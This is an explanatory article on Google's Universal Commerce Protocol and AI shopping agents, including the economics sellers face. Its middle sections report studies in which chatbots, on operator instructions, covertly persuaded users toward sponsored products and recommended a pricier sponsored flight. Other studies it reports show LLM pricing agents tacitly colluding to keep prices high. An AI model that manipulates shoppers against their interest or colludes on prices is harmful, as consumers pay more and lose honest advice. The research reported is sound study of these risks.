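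When the products differed, the agents were only about as sensitive to price as people are. A 1% higher price reduced a product's chance of selection by roughly 1.6% to 2.2%, which Allouah and colleagues found broadly similar to estimates for human shoppers. This matters because a seller's best price depends on that sensitivity. If *c* is the cost of a product and *e* is the percentage of sales lost when the price rises by 1%, the most profitable price is

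*p* = *c* × *e* / (*e* − 1).

For a product that costs $50, the formula gives a price of about $133 when *e* is 1.6, $92 when it is 2.2 and $67 when it is 4. Agents that compare everything will therefore do little to lower prices if they weigh price no more heavily than people do. Shoppers can change this to some extent, because telling the agent to prioritize price made it substantially more sensitive to price.

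The order of the products had a surprisingly large effect. For Claude Sonnet 4, a place in the top row added 1.224 to a product's score in the researchers' statistical model, while price entered the score as −1.623 × ln(price). A seller that moved up a row could therefore multiply its price by *m* without losing sales, where 1.623 × ln(*m*) = 1.224, so *m* ≈ 2.13. A $50 product could cost $106 and sell just as often. The same calculation gives these price increases for the three models:

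| Change to the listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom row to top row | 113% | 91% | 17% |
| "Overall Pick" badge | 92% | 65% | 138% |
| Rating higher by 0.1 | 35% | 67% | 28% |
| Twice as many reviews | 19% | 37% | 17% |

A "Sponsored" badge reduced a product's chances of being chosen from 10% to between 7.9% and 8.9%. Advertising can still help, because advertisers usually buy a better position along with the badge.

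UCP agents exchange structured data instead of looking at web pages, but the order of products may still affect what they choose. Allouah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a plain ranked list of product data, and the agents still strongly preferred particular places in the list. Instructing them to ignore position didn't help much. Whoever orders the list can therefore give some sellers room to charge more, even when the agent has every price.

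### A simulated market

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Microsoft researchers (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated a market in which AI agents acted for up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, either restaurants or building contractors. A customer's agent searched for businesses, asked their agents about prices and amenities, received offers and paid for one. The researchers measured the customer's benefit as the value of the order minus the price paid. They valued a suitable order at twice the average price of the items, and an order with a missing item or amenity at zero, even though the customer still paid for it.

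GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible result when they were shown the three best-matching businesses. This supports the case for lower prices, since the agents had to ask for the prices. But when the researchers lengthened the list of search results from three businesses to 100 in the restaurant market, the total benefit to customers fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a small fraction of the businesses, regardless of how many were listed.

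Agents also tended to accept the first offer. Depending on the model and the market, they chose it 60% to 100% of the time, and they almost never chose the third. A seller in such a market gains more by answering quickly than by charging less. Sellers using UCP could also end up competing on speed if an agent requested live prices from several shops and took the first acceptable one. In Google's current checkout, sellers don't compete to answer first, because the shopper chooses a listing before Google opens a session with the seller.

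The two studies had different results on whether list position affects what agents choose. In Bansal and colleagues' simulated market, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each of three identical businesses almost equally often, wherever it appeared in the search results. Position had affected both models' choices in the mock shop, so the difference probably comes from the task. Agents in the mock shop bought directly from the list, while those in the simulated market had to talk to businesses first.

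These models are from 2025. The simple mistakes became less common with newer releases, but the preference for early options has lasted longer. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), an October audit of AI shopping agents, measured marketing cues by the price premium they could offset, much as in the table above, and still found a strong bias toward the first option. Its results also varied with each model's price sensitivity, which makes it hard to rank models by how easily marketing sways them.

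### Steering toward a sponsor

If a shopping agent favors products at the top of a list, the platform can charge sellers for those positions. Affonso's *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) explores this possibility in a simulation. Platforms and sellers in the simulation each learned to exploit the agents' biases, without any agreement between them, and consumers were harmed, according to *Institutional AI* (2026), a related paper on collusion between AI models. The result depends heavily on the simulation's assumptions. Based partly on the mock-shop experiment, Affonso made the effect of position about eight to ten times as large as the effect of differences in quality and price. When position matters that much, sellers have little reason to compete on price.

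The best evidence on human shoppers comes from Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*. They asked 2,012 frequent e-book readers to choose a book from a large catalog, and secretly designated a random fifth of the catalog as sponsored. Some people used an ordinary search page, while others talked to one of five AI models, including Gemini 3 Pro.

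| How the sponsored books appeared | Share of people who chose one |
|---|---|
| Near the top of search results | 22.4% |
| First in a chatbot's list, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% |
| Same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% |

Putting the sponsored books first in the chatbot's list made no statistically significant difference compared with the search page. Instructing the chatbot to persuade made a very large difference, and the labeled and unlabeled versions did not differ significantly. Few people noticed the persuasion. Only 22.3% reported any bias when the chatbot persuaded them openly but without labels.

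The sponsored books may have been as good as the alternatives. People could exchange their book for a dollar, and those who had used a persuasive chatbot kept theirs about as often as the others. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about five percentage points. Salvi and colleagues didn't measure whether anyone paid more, but their experiment shows that an assistant can redirect a purchase on its operator's instructions, which would raise what people spend if the sponsors charged more than other sellers.

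Wu and colleagues (2026) showed 23 AI models two flights to Mumbai on similar schedules, one costing $500 to $700 and the other, from a sponsor, costing $1,200 to $1,500. The models' instructions mentioned the sponsorship, and most of the models recommended the more expensive flight. Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on twelve models in *Just Ask for a Table*. Ten open models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time on average, and two OpenAI models did so 53% of the time. The midpoints of the two price ranges are $750 apart, so travelers who followed the open models' advice would have paid an average of about $350 more than necessary.

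When the user asked for a neutral comparison table first, the rate fell to 1% for the open models and zero for the OpenAI models. The models already had the information and used it once asked. But a shopper who doesn't suspect the advice has no reason to ask for the table.

An assistant could also steer people before it recommends anything. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) examines the questions a shopping agent asks. An assistant that asks about noise before budget, for example, would help the maker of an expensive, quiet dishwasher. The study used simulated shoppers, so it can't show how often real people would change their minds.

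The experiments suggest that the "Sponsored deal" label on a Direct Offer would do little to protect shoppers if Gemini's accompanying advice were also designed to sell the product. None of this is evidence that Google instructs Gemini to favor sponsors.

### How pricing software can learn to keep prices high

Suppose agents choose perfectly and nobody steers them. Prices may still stay high if the sellers use software that avoids undercutting its rivals.

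In a simple example, two shops sell the same lamp, which costs each of them $50. A hundred customers a week buy from whichever shop is cheaper, and split evenly if the prices match. If both charge $80, each makes 50 × $30 = $1,500 a week. If one cuts its price to $75, it makes 100 × $25 = $2,500 a week until the other responds. If the other responds with a price war that leaves both at $55, each makes 50 × $5 = $250 a week from then on.

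Let *d* be what a dollar next week is worth to the shop today. Keeping the price at $80 is better than a one-week win followed by a permanent price war when

1,500 / (1 − *d*) > 2,500 + 250*d* / (1 − *d*), which simplifies to *d* > 0.44.

Almost any business values next week's money more than that. If the rival takes four weeks to notice the cut, the condition becomes *d*⁴ > 0.44, or *d* > 0.82. If there are five shops instead of two and they respond within one week, the condition is *d* > 0.79. High prices are therefore easier to maintain when there are few sellers and they can watch each other closely. The shops don't need to communicate, but each has to expect the others to respond to a price cut.

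Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues showed in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020) that pricing software could learn to collude by trial and error. They used Q-learning, a method in which a program tries different prices and updates its estimates of the long-run profit from each price in each situation. Prices usually settled somewhat below the monopoly level but well above the competitive level. When one program cut its price, the other punished it with lower prices, and both then gradually returned to the old level. The effect weakened as the number of sellers grew, but was still substantial with three or four.

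The programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn, which limited the practical danger. At one price change an hour, 300,000 rounds would take 34 years. Language models start with much of the relevant knowledge. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, gave two copies of GPT-4 control of competing firms for 300 rounds, or less than two weeks at the same pace. Each copy received both firms' past prices and its own sales and profits. The instructions were to maximize long-run profit and didn't mention cooperation, but prices rose above the competitive level.

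Small changes in wording affected prices. Reminding the agents that a lower price usually sells more units led them to set lower prices, though still above the competitive level. When the researchers replaced an agent's written plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war, the agent set higher prices. This is good evidence that fear of retaliation helped cause the high prices. In the August 2026 revision, Fish and colleagues report that the main results hold for GPT-5.2.

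Later experiments suggest that the effect is easier to disrupt than it first appears. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* that prices were 22% above the competitive level when two similar agents competed, both instructed to plan for the long term. The gap fell to 10% when one agent cared only about short-term profit, and to 7% when one had less access to market data. With three similar agents it rose to 36%, but it fell to 11% with four and 3% with five.

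Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, tested a market much like the lamp example, where sellers offer identical products and every customer buys from the cheapest, as the search-cost argument predicts. Even in this market, language models kept prices high when they saw the full history of their rivals' prices and chose a new price each round. Prices moved toward the competitive level when the models received only summaries of their own results and updated their pricing less often.

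In separate tests with products that weren't identical, hiding the rival's price and summarizing the history lowered prices most. But more conventional learning software reached competitive prices faster when it used rival prices. Two programs that did so took no more than 10,000 rounds, while programs that learned only from their own profits took a median of 600,000. Making prices easier to watch can therefore strengthen or weaken competition, depending on the sellers' software.

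There is less evidence from real markets, but it points in the same direction. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) summarizes a study of German gas stations, which found that in local markets with two competitors, margins rose after both adopted pricing software but not when only one did. It also cites a study of Amazon sellers whose automatic price changes were consistent with tacit collusion.

### What UCP changes

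UCP makes a seller's price easier for a machine to obtain. A rival's pricing software could presumably request a price from a participating shop as a shopper's assistant does, and get the current price in a standard format without having to read a web page designed for people. In the lamp example, if the rival notices the price cut in a day instead of a month, the first shop has much less time to profit from it.

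Automated price monitoring predates UCP. Calvano and colleagues cite a study of more than 1,600 best-selling items on Amazon, which found that over a third of their sellers had automated their prices by 2015. UCP might make this monitoring cheaper for smaller shops and extend it to more websites.

Rival sellers have no way to communicate with each other in the purchases that Google has described. That answers Warren's collusion claim as she worded it, but the underlying worry remains, because the agents in these experiments couldn't communicate either and could still keep prices high by watching prices.

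The number of sellers may affect prices more than how they exchange messages. If agents use UCP to compare dozens of shops, those shops should find it hard to maintain an understanding on prices. But Google's checkout still admits only selected sellers, and perhaps two or three of them offer a particular lamp. Shoppers can still buy the lamp elsewhere on the web.

Personalized discounts could undermine high prices across the market because rivals can't see them. A rival's software could see the $100 price that a shop quotes to a guest, but not the $80 it offers Ben after a conversation in AI Mode or the price it gives a member through a linked account. The drop from 22% to 7% in Keppo and colleagues' experiment suggests that sellers have more trouble punishing a rival's price cut when they can't see each other's real prices. Ana, who doesn't receive a discount, could still pay $100.

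## How products become visible in AI Mode

In the mock-shop experiments, one AI model favored products in the top row so strongly that a seller there could double its price and sell just as often. In AI Mode, Google decides which products appear most prominently. It has published a lot about what makes a product eligible to appear, but very little about how it chooses among eligible products.

### From the feed to the answer

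Suppose a shopper asks AI Mode for an electric kettle that suits green tea and keeps water warm. A shop has already listed its kettle in its product feed, and Google adds the feed data to its Shopping Graph, the dataset behind its product results. eCommerce Fastlane's *Google AI Shopping Features* puts the Shopping Graph at more than 50 billion listings. Digital Applied (2026), a marketing agency, gave a newer figure of 60 billion in May. Some of those listings may be for the same kettle at other shops.

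In May, Google (2026) announced a guide to appearing in its AI search features. According to the guide, the model turns a request into several related searches and runs them at the same time, a technique called query fan-out. Google's example is a question about a lawn full of weeds, which might produce searches for herbicides, ways to remove weeds without chemicals, and ways to prevent them. The kettle request might produce searches for temperature settings, the right temperature for green tea, and kettles that keep water warm. A product can therefore appear through a search the shopper never typed.

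Google's ordinary ranking systems then find relevant web pages, and the model uses those pages to write an answer with links. The answer can also include product listings, and Google says Merchant Center feeds can help products appear there. The guide doesn't explain how Google combines the two kinds of information, so a seller can't tell from it whether a well-ranked page about the kettle also helps the kettle's listing.

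The requirements depend on what the seller wants to appear. Search Console, mentioned below, is Google's free service for website owners.

| What appears | What the seller needs |
|---|---|
| A link to the seller's page | A page that Google has indexed and can show with a snippet, on a site included in generative AI features in Search Console |
| An unpaid product listing | An approved product in Merchant Center |
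| A buy button on that listing | Selection by Google, a working UCP connection, and a product marked for checkout |
| A cart that transfers to the seller's site | Selection by Google, UCP's cart function, and a product the seller hasn't excluded |

A kettle can meet every requirement in the table and still not appear, because meeting them only makes it a candidate.

### The new product attributes

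In January, Srinivasan announced "dozens of new data attributes" for Merchant Center, meant for AI Mode, Gemini and Business Agent. They would cover answers to common questions, compatible accessories and substitutes, and a small group of retailers would get them first. Google opened what it calls conversational attributes to retailers worldwide in May. Search Engine Roundtable listed six:

- questions and answers about the product
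- links to documents
- related products
- a title for a group of variants
- the options that distinguish variants, such as size or color
- a popularity rank

PPC Land covered a practitioner's list of eight attributes that Google connects with AI features. Either number is well short of dozens.

The question-and-answer attribute has the clearest use. Google's *Question and answer [question_and_answer]* allows up to 30 pairs per product, with up to 1,000 characters in each question and each answer. The total limit is 10,000 characters, which five pairs of the maximum length would fill. Sellers may not include prices, dates or lists of keywords.

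Google's example is a kettle. One answer gives 175°F as the setting for green tea, which would help match the kettle to our shopper's request. Another gives the keep-warm time as up to 15 minutes, which might rule the kettle out for someone who wants tea all morning. The example also mentions five temperature settings but lists only four. A real seller could easily make the same mistake, and AI Mode could repeat it to shoppers.

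According to Google's *Popularity rank [popularity_rank]*, a higher popularity rank means that a product performs better than the same seller's other products. A small shop's bestseller can therefore have as high a popularity rank as Walmart's.

Google calls these attributes "completely optional". Lengow, which has a reason to promote them because its feed software supports them, says Google doesn't document any direct ranking benefit from filling them in. They could still affect which products appear. If only one kettle's data includes a 175°F setting, Google has better grounds for recommending that kettle for green tea, even if it doesn't generally favor products with complete data.

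### Which SEO work still matters

Google's John Mueller disagreed with a prediction that UCP would kill SEO, Search Engine Roundtable reported in *Google's John Mueller Says Universal Commerce Protocol Won't Kill SEO*. Much of Google's guide is familiar SEO advice. Sellers still need pages that Google can crawl, useful images and video, and original writing. Google prefers a first-hand account to a summary of what other sites have published.

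Independent reviews matter too, because Google's AI features can show what people say about a product in blogs, videos and forums. Google warns against seeking fake mentions and tells site owners to ignore popular tactics such as creating special text files for AI systems, breaking pages into small chunks, and rewriting text just for AI.

Other work moves to Merchant Center, where the feed holds the kettle's price, stock and variants. Sellers that want checkout on Google must also enter a return policy and customer support details in their account. A shopper on a traditional product page can often work out that "graphite" and "dark gray" are the same color, but according to Google's *Prepare your Merchant Center account*, inconsistent variant data in a feed can make Google's systems hide the checkout button.

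A few days after the launch, Aleyda Solis (2026), in *What UCP Means for Ecommerce SEO*, gave online shops five tasks:

- check that their Merchant Center accounts are complete and accurate
- make the product data on their pages agree with their feeds
- describe features, uses and alternatives more clearly
- test how AI platforms present products in their category
- prepare to measure sales that AI platforms handle

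The advice of Solis, an SEO consultant, has mostly held up. Google's instructions support her warning that mismatched data could block purchases. They require sellers either to match the product identifier in the feed to the one in their checkout system or to supply a second attribute that links the two.

Solis's advice on structured data is more debatable. Structured data consists of labels in a page's code that identify things like the price and average rating. She wrote that it "becomes fundamental", while Google's later guide says AI search doesn't require it and warns against "overfocusing" on it. Both can be partly right, because Google's crawler can use these labels to check a seller's prices. They may therefore prevent a listing from being withdrawn without making Google more likely to recommend the product.

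Solis also warned that incomplete information about what a seller's UCP connection can do would mean "invisibility, even for strong brands". This is true for an agent placing an order through UCP, but too strong for AI Mode, where a product can have an ordinary listing without a UCP connection. Solis has since added to the article a free browser extension that compares product pages with feeds, and she cautions that it doesn't predict AI visibility.

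Later advice also put feeds first. On a panel described by the podcast Retailgentic, Ashish Gupta, Google's head of merchant shopping, told sellers to work on product feeds, data strength, AI advertising campaigns and UCP. Google sells the advertising, so his recommendation of it is hardly neutral.

A good position in ordinary search doesn't guarantee a place in AI Mode. Coffee Marketing's *We asked Google's AI Mode why our client's best-seller wasn't shown* describes a search for a digital shower processor, a British bathroom retailer's bestseller. The retailer held the top two unpaid positions below the manufacturer and was running prominent ads, but AI Mode left it out and sent shoppers to two smaller specialist sites. This was one search for one client, and AI answers can vary. The agency asked AI Mode to explain the omission, but a model's explanation of its output is weak evidence of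 how Google selected the sites.

### Getting the buy button

A seller controls checkout for each product through the native_commerce attribute, which has two parts. The checkout part is off unless the seller turns it on. The cart part, which lets shoppers transfer approved products to a cart on the seller's website, is on by default once the seller adds UCP's cart function.

Google excludes many goods from checkout, including subscriptions, used and refurbished items, preorders, final-sale items, and products that need special delivery or installation. It also excludes personalized goods, such as those that are engraved or monogrammed. An Etsy seller could therefore be unable to offer checkout on Google for a made-to-order ring, even though Etsy helped develop UCP.

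A seller must mark a product for checkout and also be accepted by Google. Rijo reported in October that participants in the Merchant Center UCP hub, which Google began rolling out to American sellers this fall, can choose to let shoppers transfer a cart to the seller's own site, complete the purchase on Google, or link their accounts.

A seller can use cart transfer without offering checkout on Google, so shops that prefer customers to pay on their own websites can still take part in Google's shopping tools. In a mock-up that Rijo describes, "Buy now" appears above the button for the retailer's site.

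Google's *How to onboard to the Universal Commerce Protocol in Merchant Center* tells sellers to build the technical connection, submit an interest form, and then wait for Google to select them. A seller could therefore pay for development and never get in. Sellers get the hub's tools for testing the connection only after they are selected. Google's instructions don't list the selection criteria, and Rijo found that Google's pages didn't give the number of merchants admitted.

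Google's *About Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) integration in Merchant Center* says that only pilot merchants in the United States can see the hub, although its opening screen invites merchants to "Start selling across AI surfaces", according to Schwartz (2026), in *Google Merchant Center UCP Integration Hub*.

### Does joining UCP improve ranking?

In its setup instructions, Google promises participating sellers a buy button but not a better position. Its guide to AI search mentions UCP once, as an emerging protocol that will let Google's agents do more, and leaves it out of the advice on visibility. Google's developer FAQ on UCP lists product ranking among its topics, so sellers may want to check the current wording before deciding whether to participate.

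Ordinary listings already appear in AI Mode without UCP. SALT.agency's *The Non-Technical Marketer & SEO Overview to Google's Universal Commerce Protocol* explains that products not marked for checkout keep sending shoppers to the seller's website as before. Google's promotional language can suggest otherwise. Google tells sellers that UCP "unlocks access to users on surfaces like AI Mode" and offers "expanded reach", which, taken literally, suggests that a shop without UCP can't reach people there. Digital Applied's warning that sellers without the checkout attribute are "invisible to the cart" is closer to the truth, since it concerns the purchase and not the listing.

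The buy button could still affect visibility in ways Google hasn't described. When Google extended the button to its main search results in May, PPC Land (2026) noted that Google hadn't documented how it chose which eligible listings would show an active button, or which seller would come first when several had the same product. If Google gave sellers with a button even a slight preference, a shop without one could lose its place to a competitor offering the same kettle at the same price.

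The button appeared on Wayfair's unpaid listings in February, as Search Engine Roundtable reported, but this doesn't show that the listings had moved up. Comparing sellers with and without UCP would be misleading, because the first participants included some of the largest retailers in the United States, which probably appeared often already. Joining also involves correcting variant data and updating prices more quickly, either of which might help a listing even if Google doesn't favor UCP.

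Wayfair, or another participating seller, could run a much better test by turning on checkout for a random half of 200 similar lamps and changing nothing else about the listings. It would ask AI Mode the same questions many times before and after the change. If the lamps with a checkout button began to appear more often than the others, the button would be the likely reason.

On the published evidence, a seller that declines UCP gives up the button and any sales to people who would have used it. Google hasn't announced a ranking penalty for declining. A seller that joins only to rank higher is relying on a benefit that Google doesn't promise.

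### Ads in AI Mode

Sellers can also pay to appear. In *How To Advertise In Google AI Mode For Ecommerce*, Adam (2026) says that Google builds product ads in AI Mode from the Merchant Center feed and that advertisers don't write them. A more complete feed can therefore help with both paid and unpaid listings.

Google has been placing ads among results that used to be free. PPC Land reports that sponsored products appeared first in AI Mode's product grids, then in the main search results in early April, and in the Shopping tab on April 20. In the main results, observers saw between one and four sponsored products per grid. In a grid of eight products, four ads would leave four places for unpaid listings. On a May search for "sofa bed couch", ads appeared directly above the unpaid listings, including one from Wayfair with a buy button.

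Google expanded ads in AI Mode to more countries on October 28. Schwartz (2026) reported in *Google Ads Exact & Phrase Match Eligible For AI Overviews & AI Mode* that Google also updated its advice on keywords, the search terms that advertisers choose. Ads with exact-match and phrase-match keywords, which follow those terms fairly closely, are eligible when a search shows "direct commercial intent". "Buy a green tea kettle" would presumably qualify, but "why is my green tea bitter" might not.

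UCP affects some of these ads. Google uses it to connect Direct Offers to checkout, and said in May that shoppers would soon be able to buy directly from YouTube shopping ads if the seller had integrated UCP. In September, *Google UCP Update Lets Merchants Enable Cart Transfer To Site* (Southern, 2026) described a trial of the YouTube ads.

### Small sellers

A small shop can send Google a feed, answer common questions about its products and earn good reviews without joining UCP. The longer requests people make in AI Mode may suit specialists, because a shop that knows which kettle works for green tea can supply details that a department store leaves out. The bathroom retailer's experience fits this idea, though it is only one example.

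The buy button is much harder for a small shop to get. A large retailer can assign engineers to build a connection before knowing whether Google will accept it. A shop with three employees usually has to rely on its store software provider, and Google tells such sellers to ask the provider about its plans. In March, Gupta said Google wanted "retailers of all sizes" to take part and named Commerce Inc, Salesforce and Stripe as companies that would add UCP to their platforms.

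Access will probably depend more on a shop's software than on its size. Many Shopify merchants took part when Universal Cart opened, although Google still limits who can join. A similar shop with custom software would have to pay for its own integration.

### What sellers can measure

Search Console shows how often Google's AI features display a site's pages. Google announced separate figures for this in June, in *Introducing Search Generative AI performance reports in Search Console* (2026). They have been available to all websites since August 31, according to Satish M's *Search Console AI Report* (2026). Site owners can break them down by page, country, device and date, but can't see clicks or the searches people made. The kettle shop might learn that its page appeared 1,000 times in AI answers, but not what people had asked or whether anyone visited.

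Merchant Center has a report for products called AI performance insights, which Google announced in May in *Insights for AI-powered shopping experiences coming soon* (2026). According to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Expands Merchant Center AI Performance Insights* (2026), the report went to a limited number of American accounts in July and reached Australia, Canada, India and New Zealand by early September. It covers English-language searches.

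The main figure is "share of voice". Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Merchant Center AI Performance Insights For AI Mode & AI Overviews* (2026) gives Google's method, which divides a seller's AI impressions by the total for the seller and its competitors on related searches. An impression is one appearance on a shopper's screen. If the kettle shop has 300 impressions and its competitors have 1,200, its share is

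300 / (300 + 1,200) = 20%.

If AI Mode becomes more popular, and the shop's impressions rise to 400 while its competitors' rise to 2,000, its share falls to about 17%, although more people are seeing its kettles. The share also depends on which companies count as competitors, so a seller should check the list before worrying about a decline.

Seller reports of this kind have other gaps. Merchant Center covers only unpaid listings, so each seller's share would stay the same if ads pushed everyone's free listings out of view equally. Sellers can examine only one product category at a time. According to Peak Ace, a marketing agency, the report focuses on conversational searches with shopping intent, so a shop can't use it to see how often its kettles come up when someone is only asking about green tea. In July, Southern (2026) pointed out in *Google's AI Search Data Is Growing, But The Gaps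 Remain* that Google's reports still lacked data on clicks and individual searches.

Google added three sections in September, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Merchant Center AI Performance* (2026):

- **AI Search intent** shows how products match what customers ask for.
- **AI Search terms** suggests popular words to add to product descriptions.
- **AI Attributes** identifies missing product details, such as a material or a color.

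In its guide, Google tells site owners that its AI understands synonyms and that they needn't rewrite content for it. The advice on search terms seems to conflict with this. Perhaps Google's systems handle web pages and product feeds differently. Until Google explains, a sensible seller would add a suggested term only when it is accurate and useful to shoppers, such as "variable temperature" for a kettle that has it.

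Google also divides shopping into discovery, evaluation and purchase. In Google's *AI Performance Insights*, the purchase stage describes what the shopper is doing when a brand appears. A high figure for this stage means that people who seemed ready to buy saw the product, whether or not they bought it.

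## What sellers gain and lose when the sale happens on Google

A shop that sells through the buy button in AI Mode gets an order without a visit to its site. Search Engine Journal's *Google's UCP Checkout Brings New Tradeoffs For Retailers* describes an email from a retailer who worried, soon after the launch, that customers would never see the store and that Google might show them accessories from other sellers. Whether the order makes up for the missing visit depends on how much the visit was worth, which varies widely among shops.

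### What a visit is worth

Someone shopping for a camera on a camera shop's website may also see lenses, memory cards and cases that the shop has chosen to go with it. They may join the mailing list, which lets the shop bring them back cheaply. The shop can see which cameras they compared and where they gave up, and can target them with ads later. Many large retailers also sell advertising space on their own sites, so they earn a little even from visitors who buy nothing. Visitors may also remember the shop's name, which matters most to shops that compete on expertise or taste rather than price.

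Some shops can't afford to advertise for customers who buy only one product. Search Engine Journal gives the example of a seller that pays Google $30 in advertising to win a customer who buys a $50 product. If the product costs the seller $25, the seller loses $5 on the order. The seller makes money only if the average customer adds an accessory or comes back, and checkout on Google makes customers less likely to add an accessory.

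### What the seller keeps

As seller of record, the shop receives the order, the payment and the shopper's contact details. Its own terms and conditions apply, and according to Google's FAQ for developers, the shopper must accept them during checkout. Sellers in Google's Universal Cart also send the order confirmations and handle customer support, as Constantin (2026) noted in *Google launches Universal Cart in the US*. A shop can still make a good impression with a helpful email or a carefully packed box, but only after the purchase.

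The FAQ promises sellers "full ownership of your customer relationships and data". This is a fair description of what they get from the order, but it overstates their ownership of the relationship. Google keeps a copy of the order data indefinitely unless the shopper asks to delete it. The seller also doesn't see most of what happened before the purchase. If a shopper asks Gemini to compare four cameras and rejects two for being too heavy, the shop that makes the sale doesn't learn why the shopper chose that camera.

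A seller that has a shopper's email address still needs permission to send offers to it, and under UCP, platforms are not supposed to assume consent unless the shopper has actively given it. Until Google adds its planned marketing opt-in to checkout, sellers have to get permission another way, such as through a link in the order confirmation, which fewer shoppers will probably notice.

Support for loyalty schemes is also incomplete. Google's *How to start UCP integration in Merchant Center* lists identity linking as "coming soon" to the Merchant Center hub. This feature would let members collect their benefits in Google's checkout.

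Some shops may lose more by giving up control over how they follow up on abandoned carts. When a shopper leaves a camera in the cart on a shop's own site, the shop can send a reminder or show them an ad. MediaPost's *Google Unveils 'Universal' Cart, Turns Web Into Marketplace* (2026) points out that Universal Cart changes where the cart data is stored and how advertisers can pursue the shopper. Google sends its own alerts when an item in the cart falls in price or comes back into stock. The shop doesn't have to write these alerts, but Google decides when to send them.

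In January, Search Engine Journal listed three things retailers didn't know: whether they could limit checkout to certain products, whether they could tell Google's orders from their own, and what they would learn about the shopper's path to a purchase. Google has since answered the first two. Sellers mark each eligible product, and Google's requests carry a label beginning "Google/UCP" that a shop's software can count. The Merchant Center hub has an analytics tab that covers the steps of a UCP checkout, but Google doesn't promise that it will show the shopper's earlier searches and comparisons.

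### A break-even test

Checkout on Google pays when

*g* × *P* > *s* × *Q* + *V*.

Here *g* is the share of shoppers who buy when checkout is on Google, and *P* is the seller's profit on each of those orders. *s* is the share who buy when checkout is on the seller's site, and *Q* is the profit on each of those orders. *V* is the average value of a visit to the seller's site, apart from the order. It should include only what the seller would lose by selling on Google, so it excludes the buyer's delivery address, which the seller still gets.

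Take 1,000 shoppers who are interested in one of the camera shop's products. If they all visit the site, 30 of them buy the camera, and the shop makes $40 on each, or $1,200. The visits also bring in:

- $120 from accessories, because ten of the buyers add one that earns the shop $12
- $120 from 20 email sign-ups, each worth $6 in later profit
- $50 from people who leave but come back after seeing an ad
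- $10 from advertising on the shop's pages

That adds $300, or 30 cents a visit, for a total of $1,500. At $40 an order, Google's checkout would need 37.5 orders to match the site, a conversion rate of 3.75% instead of 3%. At 4% the shop would be $100 better off with Google, and at 3.5% it would be $100 worse off. These figures are invented, and they leave out brand exposure, which is hard to price.

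When the profit per order is the same in both places, the orders have to rise by a proportion of *V* / (*s* × *Q*). A shop with thin margins therefore needs a much bigger increase than one with fat margins:

| Profit per order | Profit from 30 orders on the site | Value of the visits | Orders needed on Google | Increase needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $300 | $300 | 60 | 100% |
| $40 | $1,200 | $300 | 37.5 | 25% |
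| $100 | $3,000 | $300 | 33 | 10% |

A fee on each sale would lower *P* and raise the number of orders needed. Better placement doesn't count as a gain from selling through Google, because Google states in its FAQ that choosing this kind of checkout "does not influence how we rank your offers".

The test assumes that none of the 1,000 shoppers visits the site, which makes selling through Google look worse than it is. In practice a listing can offer both a buy button and a link to the shop, so the shop loses only the visits of people who use the button. Buyers' visits are worth more than average, say $6 each with accessories included. If 30 people buy through Google, the shop loses at most 30 × $6 = $180. Five extra orders at $40 each are worth $200, so the shop comes out ahead if at least five of the 30 wouldn't have bought the camera from it otherwise.

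The seller can't identify those five from the label Google puts on its requests. A shop that gets 30 orders through UCP may assume they are all new business when 28 of the customers would have come to its website anyway. A random test like the one Wayfair could run on its lamps would work here too, if the shop compared total profit instead of visibility and included later purchases by the same customers.

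### Ways back to the shop

Google calls its standard checkout "native checkout" and offers sellers two alternatives. One puts the seller's own checkout page inside Google's, and the other sends the shopper to the seller's site.

Google's *Embedded checkout* describes a frame within Search or the Gemini app that displays the seller's checkout page. Google can still supply the shopper's saved address and card. Google recommends the embedded version for products too complicated for native checkout, but the seller has to build native checkout as well, because Google's *Checkout Integration* makes the embedded version an optional extra.

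Embedded checkout helps a shop's branding more than its traffic. The shop keeps its own design, and the shopper can add or remove items inside the frame, so the shop may be able to suggest a memory card. But Google requires sellers to remove links that lead away from the checkout page, including "Continue Shopping" links to the homepage. The frame also opens a private, temporary session, so the shop presumably can't recognize a returning customer by an old cookie.

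Cart transfer gives the shop a real visit. Google began rolling it out in the Merchant Center hub in September, as Southern reported. It works as follows:

1. The shopper adds products to a cart in AI Mode, Search or Gemini.
2. Google sends the list to the seller's server, which creates a matching cart.
3. The shopper arrives at the seller's site with the cart already full.
4. The shopper pays there, through the seller's own checkout.

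In *Cart API*, its technical guide to cart transfer, Google advertises "opportunities for upselling and cross-selling on your website", which implies that sellers give these up with native checkout. Cart transfer is also easier to set up. According to Google's guide to the hub, sellers that use only cart transfer can skip the full product feed setup and the customer support details that native checkout requires.

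Universal Cart, which launched in October, lets shoppers pay inside the cart with Google Pay or take a one-way handoff to the store's site, as Southern (2026) reported in *Google's Universal Cart Is Live*. A shopper with a Nike shirt and a Sephora lipstick in the same cart is still buying from two sellers.

Based on the table above, a shop that makes $10 a camera and relies on accessories would probably do better with cart transfer, because Google's checkout would have to double its orders to earn it as much. A shop that makes $100 a camera loses relatively little when shoppers don't visit its site, and has more to gain from a quick purchase. With cart transfer, though, shoppers may have to type in an address and card number, and some will give up at that point.

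### Visits lost to answers and visits lost to checkout

A shop can lose a visit to AI Mode in two ways. AI Mode may answer a question about cameras so fully that the person has no reason to open the shop's buying guide, or the person may choose a camera and pay for it on Google. Only the second involves UCP, but complaints about lost traffic often don't distinguish between them.

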